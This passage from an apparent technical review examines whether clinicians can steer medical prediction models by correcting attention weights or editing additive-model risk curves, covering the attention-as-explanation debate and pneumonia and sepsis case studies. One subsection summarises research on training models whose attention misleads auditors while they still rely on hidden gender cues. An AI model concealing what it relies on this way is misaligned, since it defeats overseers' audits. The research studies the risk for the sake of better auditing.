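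It is harder to tell what the medical marks contributed. The full system adds physicians' marks to RETAIN, but it also adds a new attention generator with random draws and further training. On heart failure, the full system reached about 0.641 after the first 100 marked patients, a gain of 0.034 out of an eventual 0.054. Those patients may have been very informative, but some of the early gain may have come from the new generator, and the main text includes no version of it trained without marks.

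### A 30-year-old with normal cholesterol

Heo and colleagues describe one correction in detail. The model had failed to predict that a 30-year-old woman would develop cardiovascular disease. The physicians thought it gave too much weight to her age and to both kinds of cholesterol, and too little to smoking. They agreed with its weight on systolic blood pressure. Over the following rounds, the weights on age and cholesterol fell, the weight on smoking rose sharply, and the model predicted her disease correctly.

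The physicians had a reason for each objection. The patient was 30, well below the median age of 50 that the paper gives for women with the disease. Her HDL (protective) cholesterol was 55 mg/dL, within the normal range of 40 to 60. Her LDL (harmful) cholesterol was 102 mg/dL, below the borderline-high threshold of 130. The paper states that smoking raises women's risk by 25%.

The smoking figure is a misreading. The analysis behind it found that smoking raises the relative risk of coronary heart disease about 25% more in women than in men. Women who smoke have a much larger increase in risk than that compared with women who don't, so the physicians were probably right that the model needed to give smoking more weight.

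The argument about cholesterol is weaker. A value within the usual healthy range is still informative if it should change the estimate of risk. A normal LDL reading should lower the estimate, because people with normal LDL have a lower risk than people with high LDL. A model can't take account of that lower risk if its weight on LDL is zero.

Age is an even clearer example. The physicians wanted the model to give age less weight because the patient was much younger than most, but her youth is why age is informative. Most 30-year-olds don't develop cardiovascular disease within a year, so a model that leaves out their age will overestimate their risk.

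An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model estimates a 30-year-old woman's risk by starting from a score of −3.0 and adding −1.2 for her age, −0.2 for each of two normal cholesterol values, +0.1 for blood pressure and +0.2 for smoking. The logistic function converts the total of −4.3 to a risk of 1.3%. If the physicians remove the contributions of age and cholesterol, the total rises to −2.7 and the risk to 6.3%. This is an improvement if the woman later falls ill. But if the original estimate was right on average, 13 out of 1,000 women with the same values will fall ill, while the corrected model will predict 63.

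AUROC might not reveal this error, because a correction that raises everyone's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Comparing predicted with actual risk, especially among young patients with normal results, would be more informative.

Reassuring findings can be among a model's strongest evidence. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained language models on the discharge notes of intensive-care patients to predict which patients would die within 30 days of going home. They calculated how much each internal feature contributed to a model's score. In one set of results, palliative care raised the score by 0.18 on average when it was present, while walking independently lowered it by 0.29. A physician who marked only abnormal findings for attention would have left out walking independently, which had the larger effect.

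Whether staff recorded a value can itself be informative. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), signals from the way staff documented care were most useful for predicting deterioration over the next 12 hours. A test ordered in the middle of the night may indicate that a doctor was worried, even if the result is normal. But ordering habits differ between hospitals, so a physician could reasonably want the model to ignore this signal even though it is informative. "Not attend" is the right mark for an unreliable signal but usually not for a normal result, and the interface offers no way to distinguish the two.

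A signed score would help with this. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* describes a model that measures a feature's importance as the predicted probability with the feature minus the probability without it. Heo and colleagues' counterfactual score is also signed, and their marking screen includes a tool for calculating it. For the 30-year-old, it could have shown that her predicted risk rose when the model ignored her cholesterol. But a physician who knew she had fallen ill might have taken that rise as a reason to have the model ignore her cholesterol.

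### Random patients but no random marks

In the table of results, "random" refers to how patients were chosen for the annotators to review. The annotators still made the marks themselves. The main text doesn't include a test with random or deliberately wrong marks, so it doesn't show whether medically sound marks work better than careless ones.

The developers could easily test whether the content of the marks matters. They could run the same system with every mark set to "I don't know", which would show how much the new generator achieves by itself. They could also shuffle the marks among patients, or swap "attend" and "not attend". If the shuffled marks also took heart failure AUROC to 0.66, the physicians' judgement about individual patients would have added nothing measurable. If the swapped marks reduced AUROC, that would be good evidence that the content matters.

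A model trained on expert attention may not follow it. The main text doesn't give the loss used to train the Neural Attention Process, so it is unclear how strongly training penalises the generator for ignoring a mark. With images, *CheXthought* (2026) found that training a model on where radiologists looked did not bring its saliency maps closer to the areas they looked at, and the average correlation fell from 0.083 to −0.004.

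Mu and Chen's method is a useful comparison, although no clinicians took part. It splits the network's internal activity into thousands of features, and another language model labels each feature from ten example passages. The system suppresses a feature during training only if it is labelled an artefact unrelated to mortality, such as formatting, in all three separate runs. Suppressing artefacts improved the predictions, and suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

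That comparison shows that suppressing just any features would not have helped. But removing features related to mortality was always likely to do harm, so removing a random set of the same size would have been a harder test of the labels. Mu and Chen acknowledge that their notes all come from one institution and that clinicians should check the labels.

Heo and colleagues also tested on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so any shortcut specific to that hospital would still have worked. A trial at another hospital would give better evidence about safety, as would hiding a measurement that physicians had marked "not attend" and checking whether the prediction still changed.

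The main text doesn't give the number of physicians or how often two of them would have marked the same attention weight differently. They seem likely to disagree about a normal cholesterol value, since one might consider what is wrong with the patient and another what information the model needs. The Neural Attention Process would average their marks.

### Later systems with other kinds of expert

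Some later work on patient records uses a model instead of physicians as the source of expert attention. In *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict deaths and readmissions from hospital records. The expert is ConCare, a smaller neural network already trained on such records. During training, the language model writes out its reasoning, a prediction and a list of the features it identifies as important. It receives one reward for a good prediction and another for the overlap between its list and the features that ConCare weights most heavily. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of five with three features in common score 3/7, or about 0.43.

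This approach doesn't require physicians to mark anything, but ConCare may have learned shortcuts of its own, which the reward would then pass on to the language model. The reward also applies to a list that the language model writes, and that list can change while the prediction continues to depend on something else. Heo and colleagues' attention weights, in contrast, are part of the calculation that produces the risk.

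Removing the overlap reward lowered AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-IV from 0.772 to 0.756, a difference well within the reported spreads of 0.04 to 0.05. Unlike Heo and colleagues, Fang and colleagues also tested their system on outside data. They trained it on MIMIC-IV and tested it on Chinese records with different patients and coding, where it did better than ConCare and the untrained language model. But they tested only the full method there, so the result doesn't show what the overlap reward contributed.

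*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a different role for the clinician, who could refine the group of earlier patients behind a prediction. The system would show a summary of that group, for example 412 people of similar age and history, 78% of whom developed the outcome within 48 hours. As in Interactive Attention Learning, the main network would stay the same, and the system would recalculate only which patients it retrieves and how it combines their outcomes.

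For the 30-year-old, a physician could ask for earlier patients of the same age who smoked and had normal cholesterol, and see how many developed cardiovascular disease within a year. That percentage would already reflect any effect of normal cholesterol, so the physician wouldn't have to decide whether cholesterol deserved attention. But few 30-year-olds develop the disease within a year, so even a large hospital might find only one or two cases in such a group, too few for a reliable percentage.

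## Experiments on whether attention weights show what a model relies on

A physician who marks a measurement "not attend" assumes that its attention weight shows how much the model relies on it. Researchers in natural language processing began testing that assumption in 2019, a year before Heo and colleagues published their system, using hospital notes among other data. Their results started a dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions at all. The dispute matters for steering a model because correcting a weight is useful only if the prediction depends on it.

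### Changing the weights and watching the prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. Their main models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word. Each model gives every hidden state an attention weight $\alpha_t$ and predicts from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

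Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. One model predicted whether a summary had a diagnosis code for diabetes, and another whether a patient's anaemia was chronic or acute. The researchers ran three tests:

1. They ranked the words by attention weight and compared this with a ranking by importance, which they measured with gradients or by leaving out one word at a time.
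2. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, changing nothing else, and recorded the median change in the prediction.
3. They searched for the most different set of weights that would move the prediction by no more than 0.01.

On the medical tasks, the rankings agreed modestly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.38 to 0.47. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. For a simpler model with no recurrent network, agreement with the gradients was much higher, at 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia.

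Shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little, and the search often found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. The main exception was summaries that the model classified as diabetes. Shuffling changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words reliably indicate the disease. For summaries classified as not diabetes, the search easily found alternatives, which makes sense because that prediction depends on words being absent, and a missing word can't be given a weight. The patients whose predictions users corrected in RetainVis and Interactive Attention Learning were missed cases with low predicted risks, and attention weights may be least informative for such patients.

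Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on five clinical tasks. Attention improved the recurrent networks. For example, AUROC for predicting death within a year rose from 0.74 to 0.83, about the same as a logistic regression on word counts. But most predictions stayed the same under alternative attention weights.

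They also replaced the learned weights with weights from a separate logistic regression, without retraining the network. This is fairly close to an outside expert overruling the model's attention. AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for death and from 0.86 to 0.81 for classifying 25 conditions, but rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. The weights did matter, but someone could replace all the displayed weights and lose only a little accuracy.

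Removing a weight is a more direct test. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with models that classify reviews and online questions by weighting their sentences. For 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, the decision did not change when they removed the sentence with the highest weight or when they removed a random one. Some of these cases don't count against attention, since several sentences may contain the same evidence. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the sentence with the highest weight. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which seems right for these models.

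### Alternative weights from a trained network

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, ignoring the part of the network that computes them. A 179-word film review has 179 weights to adjust and only one prediction to preserve, so it's unsurprising that an alternative exists. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only valid one.

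"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four stricter tests. One fixed all the weights at the same value, to see whether a task needed attention at all. Another retrained the model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. They varied a lot for summaries of patients without diabetes, so the earlier search's success in finding different weights for the same prediction is weaker evidence there. The variation is still a concern for clinicians, because two equally good models could show them different reasons for the same prediction.

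In the most demanding test, they trained a new network to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Unlike in the earlier search, one set of parameters had to work for all the texts. Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes every word separately. Weights that identify important words should help this network too.

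The table reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent network | all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Recurrent network | trained to differ | 0.775 | 0.942 |
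| Simple network | all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple network | its own | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple network | from the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple network | from a network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Attention helped on both medical tasks. The original weights are not arbitrary, because they helped the simple network more than weights it learned for itself. But the test also confirmed part of the original criticism, because a trained network could match the predictions with quite different weights. On a scale from 0 (identical weights) to 0.69 (no overlap), its weights differed from the original's by 0.409 for diabetes and 0.481 for anaemia. The weights of networks trained only to copy the predictions differed by 0.098 and 0.056.

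The score of 0.503 for diabetes suggests that the alternative weights were worse explanations, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because those weights came from a more extreme network whose own F1 had already fallen to 0.690. For anaemia, the network that supplied the weights had kept its accuracy, and its weights were as helpful as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the weights staying closer to the original. The results for film reviews support their argument better. The alternative network also kept its accuracy on these reviews, but using its weights to guide the simple network reduced the simple network's F1 from 0.905 to 0.700.

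A clinician can reasonably investigate a word that such a model weights highly, but she can't conclude that the model made its prediction because of that word, or that it would have predicted something else if the weight had been on other words.

### Why different weights can give the same prediction

Suppose a recurrent network reads two visits, and only the first contains a useful finding, which the network represents by the value 2. Because it carries information from one visit to the next, it may copy that value into the second visit's state as well. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is

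$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.$$

Suppose a model gives two visits attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the states for both visits hold the value 2. The weighted sum is 2. If a clinician thinks the first visit counts for too much and changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the display changes, but the sum is still 2 and the prediction stays the same. If the states had held 2 and 0, the same correction would have reduced the sum from 1.8 to 0.2.

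Real hidden states can be similar enough for this to matter, though they are not identical. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely the hidden states within a text point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. The average was 0.61 for the diabetes task and 0.46 for anaemia, compared with 0.02 for random vectors.

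They then trained networks with a penalty for similar states. Similarity fell below 0.1 on both tasks, while accuracy barely changed for diabetes (92.3% to 92.0%) and rose for anaemia (88.5% to 90.1%). The attention weights also agreed better with integrated gradients, a method that adds up an input's effect as the input goes from a blank value to its real one. The correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.69 for diabetes and from 0.43 to 0.66 for anaemia.

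This makes the weights matter more to the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that each state represents its own word. The state for an unimportant word could still contain information about insulin from elsewhere in the summary. A clinician who lowered the weight on "insulin" would then remove only part of the word's influence.

RETAIN largely avoids the copying problem because Choi and colleagues kept recurrent networks out of the vectors it adds up. If attention weight moves from a visit with heart codes to one with skin codes, the sum changes. The 2019 experiments on recurrent networks therefore don't apply directly to RETAIN, RetainVis or Interactive Attention Learning. The better results for the model without recurrence are probably more relevant to these models.

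### An input that acts by changing the weights

A different problem with RETAIN-type models is that a code can also affect the prediction by changing the weights on other codes. This happened when the two heart drugs were added to a RETAIN record.

In a simplified model with one attention weight per visit, a patient's first visit contains a mole removal and other codes, all worth 0, and the second contains a heart code worth 3. With the mole removal in the record, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the score is $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, and the mole removal's contribution score is $0.2 \times 0 = 0$. Without it, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the score falls to 1.5. If the model adds a constant of −3 to the score, deleting the mole removal reduces the predicted risk from 35% to 18%, even though its displayed contribution was 0.

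More generally, let $u_k$ be the value of code $k$ in visit $m$, and let primes mark the attention weights and visit values after its deletion. The fall in the score is

$$s - s' = \alpha_m u_k + \sum_j (\alpha_j - \alpha'_j)\, u'_j.$$

The first term is the code's contribution score. The second is the code's indirect effect through the weights, which the score leaves out. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.9.

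A cardiologist who objects to the mole has no contribution to lower here. She might instead lower the heart code's large contribution, which would make the model ignore good evidence to compensate for bad.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

The experiments described above looked for misleading attention weights to test an argument. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead tried to build models whose attention would mislead an auditor. They trained the models to predict accurately while giving little attention to certain forbidden words.

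In one task, a model used short biographies to predict whether people were surgeons or another kind of physician. The researchers arranged the data so that words revealing gender would help. An ordinary recurrent network placed about half its attention on those words. After the special training, it placed less than 0.1% of its attention on them, but its accuracy was still 96%. The same type of network reached only 93% without the gender words, so the retrained model was evidently still using them.

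The manipulated attention weights misled participants. When shown the ordinary weights, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When shown the manipulated weights, they judged that it had influenced none, yet they rated the explanations nearly as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary weights). The exact figures mean little because there were only three participants, all graduate students, but they had no way to detect the deception from the highlighted words alone.

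The recurrent networks did this by passing information from the forbidden words to neighbouring words, as with the copied value of 2. On a gender-identification task, Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the forbidden words to zero after training, and the network still got over 99% of cases right. The accuracy of a model without recurrence fell to about 50%.

A well-meant correction can similarly lower a word's attention weight without stopping the model from using the word. Suppose a physician marks a mention of a chest drain "not attend", and developers retrain a recurrent model with a penalty on that word's attention weight. If the drain predicts the label in the training data, using it still lowers the prediction loss. Training can reduce both the loss and the penalty by moving information about the drain into other words' hidden states.

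There are several reasons to expect less concealment in practice. Pruthi and colleagues chose forbidden words that they knew the models needed, and they kept the version saved during training that put the least attention on those words without losing more than 2% of the original accuracy. A clinician may object to a code that hardly helps prediction, so preserving its influence would gain little accuracy. Concealment also didn't always work, even with strong pressure. On one film-review task, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 77% to 61%.

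A system's design can also prevent some of these workarounds. Interactive Attention Learning retrains only the attention generator, so the frozen main network can't learn to compensate for a lower weight. AILA's penalty on attention weights is closer to the deceptive training, but AILA also retrains only the attention generator.

Supervising attention can also make it more faithful. *CAMAL* (2026) trained image models to attend to regions inside segmentation masks, which outline the relevant object. When the researchers removed pixels, starting with those that received the most attention, the model's confidence fell faster than with an earlier method, as it should if attention identifies the important pixels. The result may differ from that of the deceptive models because a good mask directs attention towards evidence that predicts well, whereas the forbidden words were themselves the best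 evidence. A physician's "not attend" mark is therefore safer when the record contains enough good evidence to replace what she has ruled out.

### Attention in clinical models in 2026

Recent work supports Jain and Wallace's claim that a high attention weight doesn't establish that an input caused a prediction. It also supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the model and on what the explanation is for. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) adds that the evidence in this dispute came largely from models that classify text, so the results may not carry over to language models that generate it.

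Some of the strongest evidence against relying on raw attention comes from medical models that answer questions about images. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered up each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn, measured how far the model's answer shifted, and compared these shifts with the attention on each patch. For MedGemma, a medical model that takes both images and text, the correlation was −0.098. Fine-tuning the whole model made its answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question, but lowered the correlation to −0.168.

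On a second set of X-rays, the correlations were about +0.05 to +0.06. All of these correlations are close to zero, which means the model's attention is mostly unrelated to the patches that matter, not that it is focused on the wrong places. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its attention map could hardly explain how it used the X-ray.

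In pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly warns that differences in stains or scanners can influence attention weights, and that attention maps are easier to interpret for positive predictions than for negative ones. The second point fits the earlier results on diabetes. *CAR-MIL* (2026) tries to make attention on tissue slides more reliable by training the model so that small, structured changes in attention can change its prediction.

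The evidence is more favourable for measurements over time. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that predicts future values from irregular measurements. On data from PhysioNet, a public archive of clinical and physiological records, setting the three largest attention weights to zero raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420). *CVTA* presents this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The result shows that the model uses those variables, but showing how well the weights identify the important ones would require a comparison with removing three variables at random, which might also have raised the error.

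Deleting measurements can also produce records unlike any real patient's. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by replacing a removed value with the same patient's value for that measurement at the nearest time. They compared attention and several other explanations with their own method, which groups measurements into patterns that recur across patients. Their method was the most faithful for four of the five models tested.

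Many researchers now combine attention weights with other information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard methods for transformers, networks that apply attention in many successive layers. One multiplies the weights across layers, and the other traces the prediction back through the whole network, including the parts outside attention.

In tests on hospital records, Fan and colleagues found that a third approach, which multiplies attention weights by gradients, was the most faithful of six methods. It beat integrated gradients in four of six combinations of model and task, and random highlighting in all six. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which matters if a hospital wants explanations for more than 100,000 patients. This is good evidence that attention contains useful information about a prediction. It doesn't show that raw weights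 are faithful, because they were not among the six methods and they lack the information the gradient adds about how strongly the output responds to each weight.

These combined scores also make corrections harder to interpret, because a clinician who objects to one may be objecting to a large weight or to a strong response in the rest of the network. Interactive Attention Learning would let her change only the weight.

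## Physicians redrawing the risk curves of pneumonia and sepsis models

In the neural networks described so far, an input can affect a prediction in ways that its displayed contribution leaves out. A generalized additive model largely avoids this. It has a separate curve for each feature, such as age or temperature, reads one number off each curve for the patient, and adds the numbers up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

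Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $b$ is a constant, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution score of feature $j$. The curves can have any shape, so risk can be high at both low and high temperatures. An ordinary logistic regression can't represent this with a single weight. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of features, which appear as heat maps.

These models calculate risk directly from the curves on the screen, so a physician who redraws part of a curve changes the prediction for every patient whose value falls in that part, and for nobody else. A correction therefore always changes how the model uses the evidence. It is harder to know whether the new curve is better than the old one.

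### Asthma and a lower risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why the project's most accurate models, neural networks, were never used with patients.

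Another of the project's methods produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent these patients away without the care that had lowered their risk.

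The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern about asthma. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have rated pregnant women as low risk if those women had also received aggressive treatment.

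Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project, of whom 10.86% died. It reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so using readable curves didn't reduce accuracy here. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two problems the original study had not recognised.

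Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. In *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), a model trained on the same patients gives asthma a score of −0.2. For a patient whose other features add up to the average risk of 10.9%, that score lowers the prediction to 9.1%, and deleting it restores the 10.9%. But Caruana and colleagues believe that people with asthma have a much higher risk than others when they don't get hospital care. A score of +0.7 would double the odds and raise the same patient's prediction to about 20%. The death records don't help a physician choose between deleting the term and setting it to +0.7, because they describe patients who did get the care.

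### Editing a curve and watching the effect

The GAM Changer tool lets physicians make such edits without writing code. A user draws a box around part of a curve and can then drag that part up or down, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to match a neighbouring value, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability, Then What?*).

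The tool immediately recalculates accuracy and AUROC for all loaded patients, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. A history panel stores each edit with a note on the reason, and users can return to any earlier version. They must confirm every edit before saving the model. RetainVis, by contrast, shows new predictions only for the record the user is editing.

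Two physicians on the research team worked with colleagues to edit a pneumonia model and a child sepsis model. The table lists their main edits. For the sepsis model, breathing rate and blood pressure are given as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

| Model | Feature and range | Original curve | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Age 81 to 87 | Jumps between 86 and 87 | Straight line |
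| Pneumonia | Age over 100 | Falls to the level of people about 30 years younger | Raised to match slightly younger patients |
| Pneumonia | Asthma | Lowers risk | Deleted |
| Sepsis | Temperature 95 to 96.5°F | Peaks at about 96°F | Straight line |
| Sepsis | Temperature 103 to 104°F | Dips | Flattened |
| Sepsis | Temperature 104 to 105.5°F | Has many small dips | Forced to rise |
| Sepsis | Breathing rate below −21 | Falls | Flattened |
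| Sepsis | Breathing rate +7 to +40 | Fluctuates | Forced to rise |
| Sepsis | Systolic pressure below −15 | Falls | Raised to a score of 0.38 |
| Sepsis | Systolic pressure +60 to +80 | Fluctuates | Straight line |

The pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.853 before the edits. Wang and colleagues report that the predicted probability of death jumps by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. They don't say which patient this figure applies to, and the same change in score shifts the probability most for someone whose risk is near 50%. They worried that patients just below the jump would miss care they needed, so they raised the curve between ages 81 and 87.

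Caruana and colleagues suggest that this jump may be an artefact of the model, or that the extra deaths may be real because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. In the second case, a smooth curve describes how risk might rise with age if care didn't change at 85, rather than what happened in these hospitals.

The drop after 100 is easier to dismiss, since there were very few patients of that age and the model's margins of error were consistent with a flat curve. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, and those 28 were disproportionately women. It newly misclassified two survivors as deaths and didn't correctly identify any additional deaths, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. With only 28 patients affected, this is very little evidence about whether the edit was good.

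In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that this edit is likely to make the model generalise better to new patients. That is plausible for a dip caused by a few unusual centenarians, but they didn't test it. There is also some evidence against assuming that medically sensible models generalise better. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) compared models trained on all available features with models trained only on features that plausibly cause the outcome. The models with all the features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on familiar data and on data from new settings. Choosing features is different from smoothing a curve, but the result is a good reason to test an edited model on data from new settings before claiming that it generalises.

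### Fever, breathing and blood pressure in children

The sepsis model used records from 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its inputs were seven measurements and 83 keywords, such as "pain" or "fever", from the description of why the child came in. Its AUROC was 0.865. Its label was whether a child received treatment for sepsis, which is a doctor's decision and not quite the same as having sepsis.

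The physician suspected that the risk curve dipped between 103 and 104°F because doctors gave these children a drug to reduce the fever and waited to see whether it worked. If a child then needed treatment for sepsis, the treatment came too late to be counted in the model's data. Flattening the dip is a sensible response. But if the physician is right, these late cases are also missing from the hospital's other records, so the edited model will look worse when tested on the children whose risk it now estimates better.

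For breathing rate, the physician forced the curve to rise, which preserved most of a plateau between +8 and +28. Many children in that range have bronchiolitis or asthma and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. A straight line from +7 to +40 would have looked tidier but removed the plateau. This is probably the study's best example of medical knowledge improving an edit, because the physician used that knowledge to limit the change as well as to justify it.

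The physician also forced the curve to rise between 104 and 105.5°F so that no child would miss care by falling into a small dip, saying, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." The tool does this with isotonic regression, which finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients share. When two neighbouring scores are in the wrong order, it averages them. If 100 children at 104.2°F score 1.2 and 100 children at 104.6°F score 1.0, both groups end up with 1.1. An alarm becomes more likely for the second group but slightly less likely for the first. Raising each dip to the highest score before it would have fitted the physician's aim better, but it would have caused more false alarms.

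### False alarms and missed cases

Only 19 of the 5,000 children whose data was loaded had a systolic pressure more than 20 below normal, and the physician thought most of these readings were errors. The edit still gave these children a raised score, because the physician considered a false alarm safer than a missed case of sepsis. For the same reason, the team kept a sudden rise in risk at pressures more than 95 above normal, where the readings were also probably errors.

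There is a good medical argument for this preference. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026), children who later develop organ dysfunction often look stable when they arrive, and doctors send some of them home. The downside of the blood pressure edit is also small, since 19 children in 5,000 can cause at most four extra alarms per 1,000, and a nurse can repeat a doubtful reading.

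But a hospital can also express this preference through the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. If a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should raise an alarm when the predicted probability exceeds $1/(1+r)$, which is 5% for $r = 19$. If a physician has already added 0.6 to some children's scores as a precaution, the alarm goes off for them at an original risk of 2.8%, as if a missed case were 35 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital has then counted the same preference twice, probably without realising it.

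Changing the threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged and shows the tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. *Sepsis prediction in hospitalized children* describes a model with two thresholds. The lower one, meant to make staff more watchful, caught every episode of sepsis in the validation data. At the higher one, 14% of alerts were correct. Staff can respond differently to the two levels, which they couldn't do if the developers had raised everyone's score instead.

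Changing the threshold can't fix a dip in one part of a curve, though. If the model underestimates risk at 103.5°F, lowering the threshold enough to catch those children would also cause unnecessary alarms for other children. Editing the curve makes sense when a physician thinks the estimated risk is wrong. If the estimate is right but the hospital wants to be more careful, it can change the threshold instead. The sepsis edits reflect both reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would have edited the model differently if they had preferred missed cases to false alarms, as they might for prostate cancer screening. A hospital that adopts the edited model also adopts the physician's preference for false alarms over missed cases.

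### Why more data from the same hospital can't confirm the asthma edit

If a hospital sets asthma's score to zero but its doctors still send people with asthma to intensive care, those patients will still die less often than average. The edited model will then overestimate their risk, and the unedited model will look more accurate when both are tested on next year's patients. Caruana (2022) makes this point about the pneumonia model in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, noting that learning such patterns gives it high test accuracy. He adds that the original model is the right one for a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under ordinary care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care, however, needs to know what would happen without it.

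Medical records contain many such effects. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data, from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). The odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, was also associated with better survival.

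In more recent intensive-care records, predicted risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, while the use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. This pattern grew stronger between two successive versions of the database as care changed. A hospital that retrains its model on newer records may therefore have to look for new treatment effects as well as repeat its old edits.

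Physicians can find these effects when treatment reverses a risk, because the curve slopes the wrong way. They are much less likely to notice when treatment only makes a risk smaller. Suppose a disease raises the score by 1.0 without treatment, and treatment lowers it by 0.6. The curve shows +0.4, which agrees with medical knowledge, so nobody edits it. Yet it underestimates the risk to an untreated patient by 0.6, a larger error than the asthma score would have if asthma itself had no effect on risk. All the patients in the pneumonia data were in hospital, so every curve in the model may have this problem, and deleting the asthma term corrects only one of them.

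van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, argue that a model meant to guide treatment should predict the risk under each specific option, such as starting a drug or not starting it. They give the example of a woman in New Zealand whose predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. The drug almost certainly isn't harming her. Doctors tend to prescribe it to people who already have a higher risk, and the model doesn't know about all of their earlier hypertension.

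A physician could delete the medication's effect so that both predictions came out the same. This would remove the absurd suggestion that the patient should stop taking the drug, but the model still couldn't estimate her risk if she did stop. According to van Geloven and colleagues, that requires a randomised trial or methods designed to estimate causal effects from ordinary records, which rest on their own assumptions.

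### Where a deleted effect can remain

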